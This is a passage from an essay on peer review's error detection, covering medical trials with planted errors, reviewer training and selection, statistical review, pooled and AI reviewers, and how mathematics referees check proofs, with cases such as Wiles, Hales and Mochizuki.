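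The comparison shows only that stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers with no reason to stop also missed most of the errors. It doesn't refute Greenhalgh, because the reviewers' own recommendations determined which group they were in. Someone who notices little has little reason to reject, so the group that did not reject will include disproportionately many careless or inexperienced readers. The reviewers who rejected may still have noticed much more than they wrote down.

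The figures from Baxt and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much underreporting could matter. The 82 reviewers who did not recommend rejection identified about 27% of the major errors on average, and the 117 who did recommend it reported 39%. If those 117 had noticed twice as many as they reported, or 78%, the average for all 199 would rise from 34% to 57%. Even with this generous correction, a typical reviewer would have missed about four major errors out of ten.

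Schroter and colleagues made their papers very poor on purpose and considered rejection the right recommendation. For the first paper, 58% of the reviewers who did no more reviews recommended rejection, as did 70% of those who completed at least one more. Reviewers may stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper, but that can't explain the 30% to 42% who did not recommend rejection. They either had not found enough or did not think what they had found was serious.

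Not all of these reviewers favoured publishing the paper as it stood. The form offered publication with no revision, minor revision or major revision, rejection, and "other", and asking for major revision can be a polite way to reject a paper. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, which counted acceptances and revisions separately, only 8% of reviewers recommended acceptance, while 34% asked for a revision. The share who did not reject is therefore an upper limit on individual reviewers' false acceptance rate. The journals' own rate is unknown, because the trials did not have editors decide whether to accept the manuscripts.

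The verdicts still give Greenhalgh some support, since most reviewers advised the editor to reject these papers after reporting only two or three of the major errors. It is less clear that they did so because of the errors. About two thirds of reviewers recommended rejecting the first of the three corrupted papers, but under Smith the *BMJ* turned down roughly three in four reviewed papers anyway, including sound ones that it found less interesting. An editor's decision differs from a reviewer's recommendation, but the comparison suggests that some of these reviewers might have rejected the original too. Schroter and colleagues did not send out the uncorrupted versions to find out.

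### How far the setting distorts the numbers

The *BMJ* reviewers in the largest trial were unpaid volunteers who knew that the papers were part of a study. They may have made less effort than they would for a real author whose career could depend on the decision, or more because they knew that somebody would mark their work. Schroter and colleagues mention both possibilities but can't say which effect was stronger.

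Godlee had already tested part of this. Two of her groups received the paper as an ordinary submission with the authors' names on it, but only one of them knew about the study. She reported that these two groups found a combined average of 1.9 errors, and that performance didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. So knowing about the trial probably doesn't change the count much, at least at that journal. Secrecy can upset reviewers, however. Martyn's editor says that a few felt tricked when they learned the truth and wrote angry letters. Okike and colleagues compromised. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), the journal told potential reviewers that a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out, without revealing which manuscript it would be.

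The time reviewers spent may also distort the results. In the *BMJ* training trial, reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript with training and 109 without, according to Bruce and colleagues. Most surveys of how long a review takes report five hours or more. Either the volunteers hurried, or survey respondents overestimate how long their reviews took. If the volunteers hurried, a reviewer who spent a whole day on a real submission would presumably find more errors. But among the readers studied by Cole and colleagues, the correlation between time spent and errors found was only 0.22.

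Some reviewers in the *BMJ* trial searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues explain that this could have affected them in opposite ways, since some assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realized that somebody had added errors to it and looked harder. The researchers also worried that the papers' subjects lay outside the reviewers' fields, although they had chosen trials about medical records and communication because these concern every branch of medicine. A reviewer who knows the research on medical records would be more likely to notice an error of context than a heart specialist would.

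The people who did not take part are a more serious problem. Half of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues assessed did not join the trial, and almost half of Godlee's never sent a report. If these were the busiest or least interested reviewers, the averages overstate how well reviewers do. There is some evidence for this, since reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, while those who continued had found 2.67. This bias matters only if the same people do accept ordinary invitations, because a journal doesn't get a report from someone who declines to review.

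The choice of manuscripts limits the trials more than the choice of reviewers does. Almost all the trials used a report of a medical experiment, and Schroter and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of study. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a broader set, made for doctors in training, of five papers from the journal *Neurology* with ten errors added to each. Two were randomized trials, and the others were a review, an observational study and a study of a diagnostic test. Giving such a set to experienced reviewers could show whether the detection rate changes with the type of research.

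Real submissions also rarely contain nine major errors, and the *BMJ* would not usually have sent papers this bad to its reviewers. A reviewer who misses six of the nine can still recommend rejection because of the other three, but a reviewer who misses a paper's only major error has none to base a rejection on. In the first *BMJ* paper, about half of the reviewers reported the biased randomization, and fewer reported each of the other major errors. A reviewer given an otherwise good paper would have more attention for a single error but less reason to become suspicious.

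## Whether training, specialists or more reviewers catch more

Reviewers who report three of nine errors may be close to the limit of what a busy expert can see, or journals may be choosing, training and combining reviewers badly. Short training courses lead reviewers to report at most about one more error, and a reviewer's rank and experience barely predict the quality of the report. Adding reviewers should help more, but the evidence for this comes mainly from calculations, and the simplest calculation overestimates the gain.

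### Training

In the *BMJ* trial with nine major errors planted in each paper, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both courses covered what the journal's editors wanted from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. On the next paper, two to three months later, self-taught reviewers found an average of 3.14 major errors (35%) and workshop participants 2.96 (33%), compared with 2.13 (24%) for untrained reviewers.

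The advantage had shrunk by the third paper, about six months later. The averages were then 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's result on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. The untrained reviewers had improved more, perhaps through practice, while the trained ones had not got worse.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) is slightly more favourable to training. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. These figures appear to come from the third *BMJ* paper, with the two trained groups combined. Combining them makes the estimate more precise, and the confidence interval for the difference (0.20 to 0.90) excludes zero. Some benefit may therefore have lasted, but it is about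 half an error, and Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate. Of the ten trials in the review, only this one measured whether training helps reviewers detect errors.

Training had a clearer effect on recommendations. After it, 92% of self-taught reviewers and 84% of workshop participants recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the untrained group. For the third paper, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the untrained group. An editor might value this more than finding one more error, since the papers deserved rejection. But the trial included no sound papers, so the reviewers may only have become harsher.

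The self-taught group's results may also overstate the package's benefit. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers who never opened it also ignored the request to review the second paper, which would have left the more motivated reviewers in the average. Most trainees expected to improve, including 81% of those asked at the workshops. But editors who marked the reports without knowing about the errors scored the self-taught group only slightly higher than the untrained group, at 2.85 against 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

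Feedback and mentoring have done no better. Bruce and colleagues describe trials at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which reviewers saw the marks editors had given their reports, or new reviewers discussed their reports with a senior colleague before submitting them. Across all the training trials they compared, report quality did not improve. These trials were weak, though. One assigned 150 reviewers to feedback or no feedback but could analyse only 22.

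None of this rules out longer training. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that links extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews, although people who choose such training may already check methods carefully. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer, structured programmes that include practice on test manuscripts, so that trainers can measure how well each person finds faults. But *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach established researchers by the time they start to review.

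### Experience and rank

Journals that can't easily train reviewers to do better might instead try to select better ones. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested whether reviewers' training and experience predict the quality of their reports. They surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who had written 2,856 reports over four years. Editors had rated each report from 1 to 5.

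Reviewers' academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded study did not predict better reports. Reviewers who worked at university-run hospitals did somewhat better, as did those less than ten years out of training. But given one acceptable report and one unacceptable one, a model using all the reviewer characteristics would have identified the acceptable report only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

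The journal had dropped reviewers who regularly got low marks, which made prediction harder. Only 7% of the reports in the study were unsatisfactory, and a study that included the dropped reviewers might have found stronger patterns.

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question. In one, at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, the highest-status reviewers wrote the smallest proportion of good reports and refused the most invitations. In another, at the *BMJ*, reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. The time reviewers said they spent did not predict quality.

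A third study reported a much stronger result. Reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good report if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, were known to the editor and did not know who had written the paper, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. Only 4% of reviewers had all four, so a journal could not send most of its papers to such people. The marks for report quality also came from a new scale that nobody had validated.

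All five studies used editors' ratings of the reports. An editor can see whether a report is detailed, fair and well argued, but usually can't see which errors the reviewer missed. A senior specialist who writes two blunt sentences about a fatal flaw might get a lower rating than someone who writes a longer but less useful report. The studies are therefore good evidence that seniority doesn't produce reports that editors like, but weaker evidence about who finds errors.

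### Statisticians and checklists

Medical papers often contain statistical errors that a doctor would miss. *Statistical reviewing for medical journals* lists 13 surveys, published between 1966 and 1996, that judged the statistics in medical papers. The share of papers with acceptable statistics ranged from 10% to 61% and was below half in ten of the surveys. The surveys defined errors differently, so their results can't be averaged into one figure.

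Two trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal of internal medicine, tested whether adding a statistical reviewer improves manuscripts. According to Bruce and colleagues, it improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average manuscript with a statistical reviewer would score higher than about 72% of those without one. The confidence interval was wide (0.19 to 0.98) because the comparison included only 105 manuscripts. One of the trials also lost almost half of its manuscripts before the analysis.

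But the scores covered the reporting, not the research, so a statistician who persuades the authors to explain their analysis raises the score even if the analysis is wrong. If a statistician finds a fatal error and the paper is rejected, there is no improved manuscript to score. The trials support hiring statisticians but don't show how often they catch errors.

Bennett, Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, cite a survey in which 36 of 107 editors of biomedical journals rarely or never used specialized statistical review. Bennett and colleagues also report a shortage of statistical reviewers. When they ran an online workshop for statisticians and other quantitative researchers in 2025, 70% of those who registered had never reviewed a paper's statistics.

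Giving reviewers a checklist costs less than hiring a statistician. The best-known checklist in medicine is CONSORT, which lists what a report of a randomized trial should contain. One item is whether the people enrolling patients could find out which treatment the next patient would get. A reviewer who isn't a statistician can still see when a paper doesn't mention this.

Yet reviewers let many such omissions through. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, compared the submitted and published versions of 93 trial reports, all from journals that endorsed CONSORT and published their reviews. Of the 59 submitted reports that didn't explain how the researchers had concealed the next treatment assignment, nine (about 15%) included the explanation when published. By the same calculation, about 24% of reports that lacked the method of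 generating the random sequence added it, as did 22% of those that lacked the sample size calculation.

These figures come from real papers, so they complement the results from planted errors. They are not detection rates, because authors sometimes ignored a reviewer's request and the sample excluded papers that the journals had rejected. Reviewers also made some reports worse. In 15 cases, authors added analyses that a reviewer had requested without saying that they were not in the original plan. Unplanned analyses make it more likely that an impressive result will arise by chance.

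Reminding reviewers about the checklist hardly helps. Cochrane combined two trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals asked reviewers by email to check CONSORT-type items. The share of items reported adequately rose by two percentage points, and the true effect may have been zero. Bruce and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit in two trials at *Medicina Clínica* where a reviewer used a checklist (0.19 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61).

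Giving someone the specific job of completing the checklist may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers took a short course and then assessed trial reports with an online tool based on CONSORT. They identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers. They had one task and a form to follow, while the usual reviewers had many other things to consider. This approach suits missing information because anyone can learn what a report should include. It would help less with a plausible error in a complete, well-organized report.

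### What extra reviewers add

A journal can also use more reviewers. The first *BMJ* paper found a 29% detection rate, so if every error is equally hard to find, each reviewer has a 71% chance of missing any given error. If reviewers also work independently, the chance that three all miss it is 0.71³, or about 36%. Three reviewers would therefore find about 64% of the errors between them.

But errors differ in difficulty. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each error in one half of the list and a 7.4% chance in the other half, which still averages 29%. Three reviewers would find 87.5% of the easy errors but only 21% of the hard ones, or 54% overall, because the extra reviewers would mostly find the easy errors again.

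| Independent reviewers | Found if all errors are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half hard | Hard errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% | 14% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 21% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% | 32% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% | 54% |

If a reviewer finds an error with probability *p*, then *n* independent reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When errors vary in difficulty and there are two or more reviewers, the average of this probability over all the errors is always higher than its value at the average *p*. The 64% is therefore the most that three independent reviewers with the same strengths could be expected to find, and the expected share is lower if some errors are harder to find than others.

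How much lower the figure is depends on how much the errors vary in difficulty, and the example with two equal halves is only an illustration. About half of the *BMJ* reviewers found the biased randomization in the first paper. If the other eight errors were all as hard to find as one another, three reviewers would still find 63% of the errors. The true figure would be lower if some of the eight were much harder to find than others, as the errors about a study's context seem to have been.

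In the study by Cole and colleagues, 260 readers detected an average of 4.7% of the discrepancies. If all the discrepancies had been equally hard to find, the chance of every reader missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. Yet nobody noticed the impossible heart failure score. An ordinary reader is so unlikely to find some errors that adding more ordinary readers is pointless.

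Adding a reviewer with different strengths may help more than adding another ordinary one. In the earlier example, half the errors are easy and half are hard, and an ordinary reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and a 7.4% chance of finding each hard one. If a specialist had the reverse chances, the two together would find 54% of all the errors, as many as three ordinary reviewers. They would also find 54% of the hard errors, compared with 21% for the three ordinary reviewers. This is the best argument for sending a paper to a statistician as well as a doctor, although no trial has measured how much the errors they find overlap.

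Even on cautious assumptions, adding a second reviewer raises the detection rate more than a training course does. Training raised the rate on the second *BMJ* paper by about ten percentage points, while a second reviewer adds 16 points in the unequal example. But a journal can train a reviewer once and benefit on several papers, whereas it has to find an extra reviewer for every paper. At five hours a review, three reviewers spend 15 hours on a paper, and many of the reviewers editors invite already decline.

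The calculation also assumes that the editor combines the reports sensibly. If only one of three reviewers reports a fatal error, the editor has to recognize that the other two missed it. With ten reports, the editor would learn of more real errors but would also have more mistaken criticisms to dismiss.

### How far reviewers agree

Independence is hard to check, and most research on agreement compares scores or decisions instead of errors. The best-known experiments took place at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014, its organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with several times as many papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

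The two results describe the same decisions, though they sound very different. The conference accepted roughly a quarter of its submissions, so the committees could agree on most papers by rejecting them. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would disagree on 37.5% of papers. The real committees did better than that, but not by much. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

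Neither experiment could measure how many errors the committees missed, because nobody knew which papers contained any. Like the correlation between journal reviewers' ratings, the results show agreement about a paper's merit, not its errors.

If two reviewers each find three of a paper's nine errors and recommend rejection, their recommendations agree whether they found the same three errors or six different ones. But the editor learns of twice as many errors in the second case. If reviewers disagree because they notice different faults, disagreement is a reason to use more of them. Making reviewers more consistent could reduce the number of errors they find together, if they all learn to look for the same things. The two small trials in Cochrane's review that tried to improve agreement, both with grant reviewers, had little or no clear effect.

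The overlap between two reports can also help an editor estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer reports four real errors, and two of the errors appear in both reports. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so perhaps she finds half of all errors. That would put the total at eight, including two that neither reviewer found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. But the method underestimates the total when some errors are harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. For the list with equal numbers of easy and hard errors, it would give an estimate of about six errors instead of the actual nine.

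### AI tools as added readers

AI systems can add readers at very little cost. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Pooling helped a lot, but at the detection rates Litvak lists, eleven systems would together have missed almost none of the errors if their misses were independent and the errors equally hard. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, such as the authors' statement that they had reported all of their measures and exclusions. Results also vary with the system and the type of error. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, report that their AI reviewer found 27% of planted logical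 errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative they tested.

The 71% and the 29% from the *BMJ* do not show that AI systems are better reviewers, because no human reviewers read Litvak's papers. Litvak also partly chose how difficult the errors were, having replaced an earlier set that the AI models found too easily. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and an editor would have to work out which of them were right. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms, on papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and put the rate below 10% for most systems, though they relied largely on other AI models to judge the comments. The value of an AI system as an added reader depends on how many errors it finds that the human reviewers miss, and measuring that would require giving both the same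 papers.

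## What a referee checks in a mathematical proof

A mathematics journal usually relies on one referee, so the assurance that acceptance gives depends on how much of the proof that person checked. Referees who describe how they work say they study a few parts of the proof closely and take much of the rest on trust. Most editors know this and still value the reports.

### What editors expect

In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking, six thought that a referee should check all the proofs in a paper in detail, and five thought that checking some of them was enough. One of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checked only some. On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Those at top journals said 61% and those at mid-level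 journals 42.5%, but only four editors from each level replied. Editors rarely learn what a referee missed, so these percentages are impressions.

Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed set a similar standard, and one gave the author 100% of the responsibility for correctness and the referee 85%. In the reports Greiffenhagen collected, some referees certify that everything is correct, some write that the results "seem correct", and some admit that they didn't check every step. By the time a sketchy report arrives, the editor has often held the paper for months and may not want to start again with another referee. One editor admitted to "grudgingly" publishing most papers with such reports.

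Readers can't tell from a published paper whether its referee worked on it for six weeks or just read the introduction and glanced at the proofs. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, believes that most papers in most refereed journals get only the quick reading. He was writing an opinion piece and relied on his own reading, in which he often finds mistakes. Greiffenhagen's editors were less pessimistic about good journals, though several thought that low-ranking ones hardly referee at all. Another thought that low-ranking journals get more careful refereeing, because they ask people who receive fewer requests and so have more time to read.

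### How referees say they read

At the most prestigious journals, editors first ask senior mathematicians for quick opinions on whether the result matters. If the opinions are favourable, the editors ask someone else, often a younger mathematician, to check the proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees explained that older referees who can see how to prove a lemma (a minor result used to prove the main one) tend to skip the author's proof of it.

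A referee can learn a good deal from the statement of a theorem alone. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians for a 2017 study that Greiffenhagen summarizes. The mathematicians compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only the ones that looked surprising or suspicious. A theorem may look suspicious because it seems too strong, or because the author's methods seem too weak to prove it.

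Next the referee looks for the overall strategy. One interviewee described finding the skeleton of the argument and sorting its steps into those that known techniques could plausibly handle and those the interviewee had no idea how to do. The interviewee might never check the plausible steps but could spend a long time on the others, because they contain whatever is new in the paper.

Specialists often know in advance where the risky steps are because they have tried the problem themselves. One expert, given a 70-page paper on a well-known question, opens it at page 37 "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees also become suspicious when a careful author suddenly gives less detail, and may want to check every word of that passage. This approach makes sense if errors gather at the difficult points. But authors check those points too, and an error is more likely to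 survive in a step that both author and referee consider routine.

When referees can't see why a step holds, they can try to prove it or test it on examples. Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge proofs and found that they sometimes settled a doubtful step by trying examples or arguing informally, without deriving it (*How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof*, 2008). Testing examples can refute a false claim in minutes, but it can't prove a general one.

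Not every referee runs such a test. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, examines a formula that Vassilev-Missana published in a refereed journal in 2016. It relates ζ(s), the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*, to P(s), the same sum over prime numbers only. In an equivalent form, the formula is

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s).

At s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230, so the formula is false. Brent also disproves it without a computer by writing both sides as sums. The right side contains only terms for numbers with at most two different prime factors, while the left side has a term for 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. Brent found the error because another mathematician had used the argument in a claimed proof of a famous conjecture.

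Referees take the remaining steps on trust. One, who found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent, told Greiffenhagen that they had "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Referees also check a new PhD's work more strictly than that of someone whose theorems have held up for years, although they become warier when a well-known author moves into a new field. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments attributed to either mathematicians or undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments depended on the attribution.

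One editor defended this trust by saying that refereeing would break down if every paper had to meet the same standard of checking. That is probably true, and an author's record is evidence. But the same editors worry about subtle errors in the papers referees have the most reason to trust, which are technical papers by very good mathematicians, especially when everybody expects the theorem to be true.

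Referees also differ over whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors, according to Greiffenhagen's account of a 2014 survey of 54 mathematicians by Mejía-Ramos and Weber. These differences make a second reader more useful. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) reports that many mathematicians will not rely on a theorem in their own proofs until several experts have checked it. It argues that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely.

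### Gaps and mistakes

Referees rarely report a mistake that invalidates a theorem. They far more often report a gap, where they can't see how the author got from one line to the next. The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Geist and colleagues cite, distinguishes steps that an author checked but omitted for brevity from steps that the author never checked. The two look the same on the page, so the referee has to ask the author which kind of gap it is.

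Most of these questions have easy answers. One of the referees in Greiffenhagen's collection wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Another wrote that a theorem might be correct but that one place in its proof was unclear, and that a main result would fail if the author's argument there was wrong. Authors who try to fill a gap sometimes discover that they can't, and withdraw the paper. In such a case the referee only questioned a sentence that didn't make sense, without identifying an error. A trial that counted the errors named in referees' reports, as the medical trials do, would not count that question.

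Occasionally a referee doubts a proof but can't find a mistake in it. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both thought was wrong, without finding the mistake. Another editor couldn't get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, then learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found the mistake either.

An editor may then have to decide without knowing whether the proof is correct. Geist and colleagues describe how the journal *Econometrica* handled Arrow and Debreu's theorem on economic equilibrium in 1953. An associate editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the argument thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, based on a few lines from another referee and comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly himself. Economists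 soon accepted the theorem, but the editors had not relied on anyone verifying the proof.

### Experiments on short proofs

For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments while a camera recorded their eye movements. The first four were offered as proofs that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*.

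| Argument | Mathematicians who called it valid | Students who called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd and even cases, with clear mistakes | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 2. Proof by contradiction | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 3. Direct proof with no reason given for the key step | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| 4. Assumes what it should prove | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
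| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with a false step | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes, and the mathematicians rejected them every time. The mistake in argument 6 is quite plausible. The proof supposes that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, multiplies them together and adds 4. It then relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 must have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. But 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor is 3. The theorem is true, so a referee who checked only whether the result was reasonable would have missed the mistake.

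The mathematicians who rejected flawed arguments 36 times out of 36 had a much easier task than the reviewers who reported a third of the errors in a medical manuscript. The arguments were only a few lines long, and the mathematicians had to judge only whether each was valid, without naming the mistake. They were also strict, and half of their votes on the other three arguments were rejections. The result shows that mathematicians can recognize a bad step when they concentrate on it, but it provides little evidence about whether a referee will concentrate on the right step in a 50-page paper.

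Argument 3 shows why the mathematicians disagreed about the rest. It infers "3 divides *n*" from "3 divides *n* × *n*" without explanation. The step is correct because 3 is prime. It would fail for 4, which divides 6 × 6 but not 6. A reader can regard the step as a standard fact that needs no mention or as the whole of what needs proving. Five of the mathematicians accepted the argument and seven rejected it, so a single referee's verdict would have depended on which of them the editor chose.

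In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. To test whether those who accepted it had missed a problem, the researchers gave them a reason that others had raised for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, which suggests that they had a different standard. Those who rejected the argument were more confident, though, so some of those who accepted it may have had doubts.

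Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. Participants disagreed about a proof by picture and a proof that relied on a computer, and they knew that others might not share their views on these.

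The eye movements also cast doubt on what referees say about their reading. Some of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they skimmed a proof for its structure before reading the details. But in Inglis and Alcock's experiment, mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time had passed, much too late for an initial skim. One described skimming first in a conversation after the experiment, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. The proofs may have been too short to need an overview, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence that mathematicians skimmed whole research papers either. Referees' accounts of what they skip may also be unreliable.

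The recordings showed that mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines. In argument 6, this happened mainly where a line needed a reason that the author hadn't given. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians seem to have been looking for missing reasons, which is also how a referee finds a gap.

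No comparable experiment has measured how often referees catch errors in full-length papers, and *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* describes the evidence on how often published proofs are wrong as little more than anecdotes. Agreement between referees is a poor substitute for a detection rate. Geist and colleagues measured how closely referees' recommendations agreed at conferences, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. But referees at these computer science conferences may openly say that they didn't check the details, so they can agree about a paper without having read its proofs. Löwe, one of the researchers,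 has also argued that agreement between raters can't show whether mathematical knowledge is unusually certain.

### Wiles, Hales and Mochizuki

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. He submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. According to Greiffenhagen, two referees spent a whole summer understanding the proof and emailed Wiles questions every day. He could answer nearly all of them easily. Then one referee, Nick Katz, asked about a step that Wiles couldn't justify, and the gap turned out to be a fundamental flaw. As Brent tells it, Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were almost ready to give up in September 1994 when Wiles saw how to repair the proof with a method he had abandoned three years earlier. The corrected version appeared in 1995.

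Katz had missed the flaw when he attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof. He was just as expert then, so he probably caught it as a referee because he could stop at a line for as long as it took to understand it, which he couldn't do in a lecture. Refereeing at its best can catch such a flaw, but it takes a lot of effort. Referees normally spend eight to ten hours on a paper, and few would give up a summer for a theorem that wasn't famous.

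Fame can make a reader hesitate, though Wiles's reputation didn't stop Katz from pressing him. In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a competition with an essay that claimed to prove the solar system stable, and the three leading mathematicians who judged it awarded him the prize. Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing the essay for printing, found a passage he couldn't follow. Brent quotes him as writing that he would have immediately called it a great mistake "if the author were not what he is". Poincaré admitted the error in December 1889, after the journal had printed the essay and begun to distribute it.

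Referees can't fully check some proofs, even with great effort. Thomas Hales once wondered whether he could cite a theorem by Frederick Almgren whose proof ran to 1,728 pages. He thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to trust it. Referees had a similar problem with Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales completed his proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data.

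The *Annals* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all of the computer calculations. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, so acceptance meant that the referees had looked for a fatal error for years and failed to find one. Hales wanted more certainty, and led a project that finished formalizing the proof in 2014. Length is now a problem with AI-written proofs too, including one of 166 pages whose independent review was incomplete when Gusev and Bernal Neira described it.

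Hales's referees doubted only whether anyone could check everything, but experts disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is a proof at all. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In this example *d* is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, much smaller than *c*. The conjecture says that such cases are rare. For any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many examples have *c* larger than *d* raised to that exponent.

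Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, posted his proof in August 2012. It ran to more than 500 pages and depended on a new theory of his own, so few people could read it without years of preparation. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in 2018. They concluded that "there is no proof", because one step had a problem too severe for small changes to repair. Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi replied that there was no gap and that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory.

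A refereed journal published the proof in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's editor in chief, although the journal said he had taken no part in the decision. The referees' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the referees had an answer to the objection or how they checked the disputed step. Acceptance therefore persuaded few people who had doubted the proof.

In 2021, Brent described the status of Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture as unclear, and the disagreement was still unresolved in 2025. Mochizuki and a small group of supporters maintained that the proof was correct, but most number theorists still considered the conjecture unproved.

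## Wrong proofs that stood for years

Experts objected to Mochizuki's proof before a journal published it. In other cases, experts accepted a proof and someone found the flaw years or decades after publication. Two of these errors need little background to follow, and in both the faulty step closely resembles a valid one.

### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that it failed.

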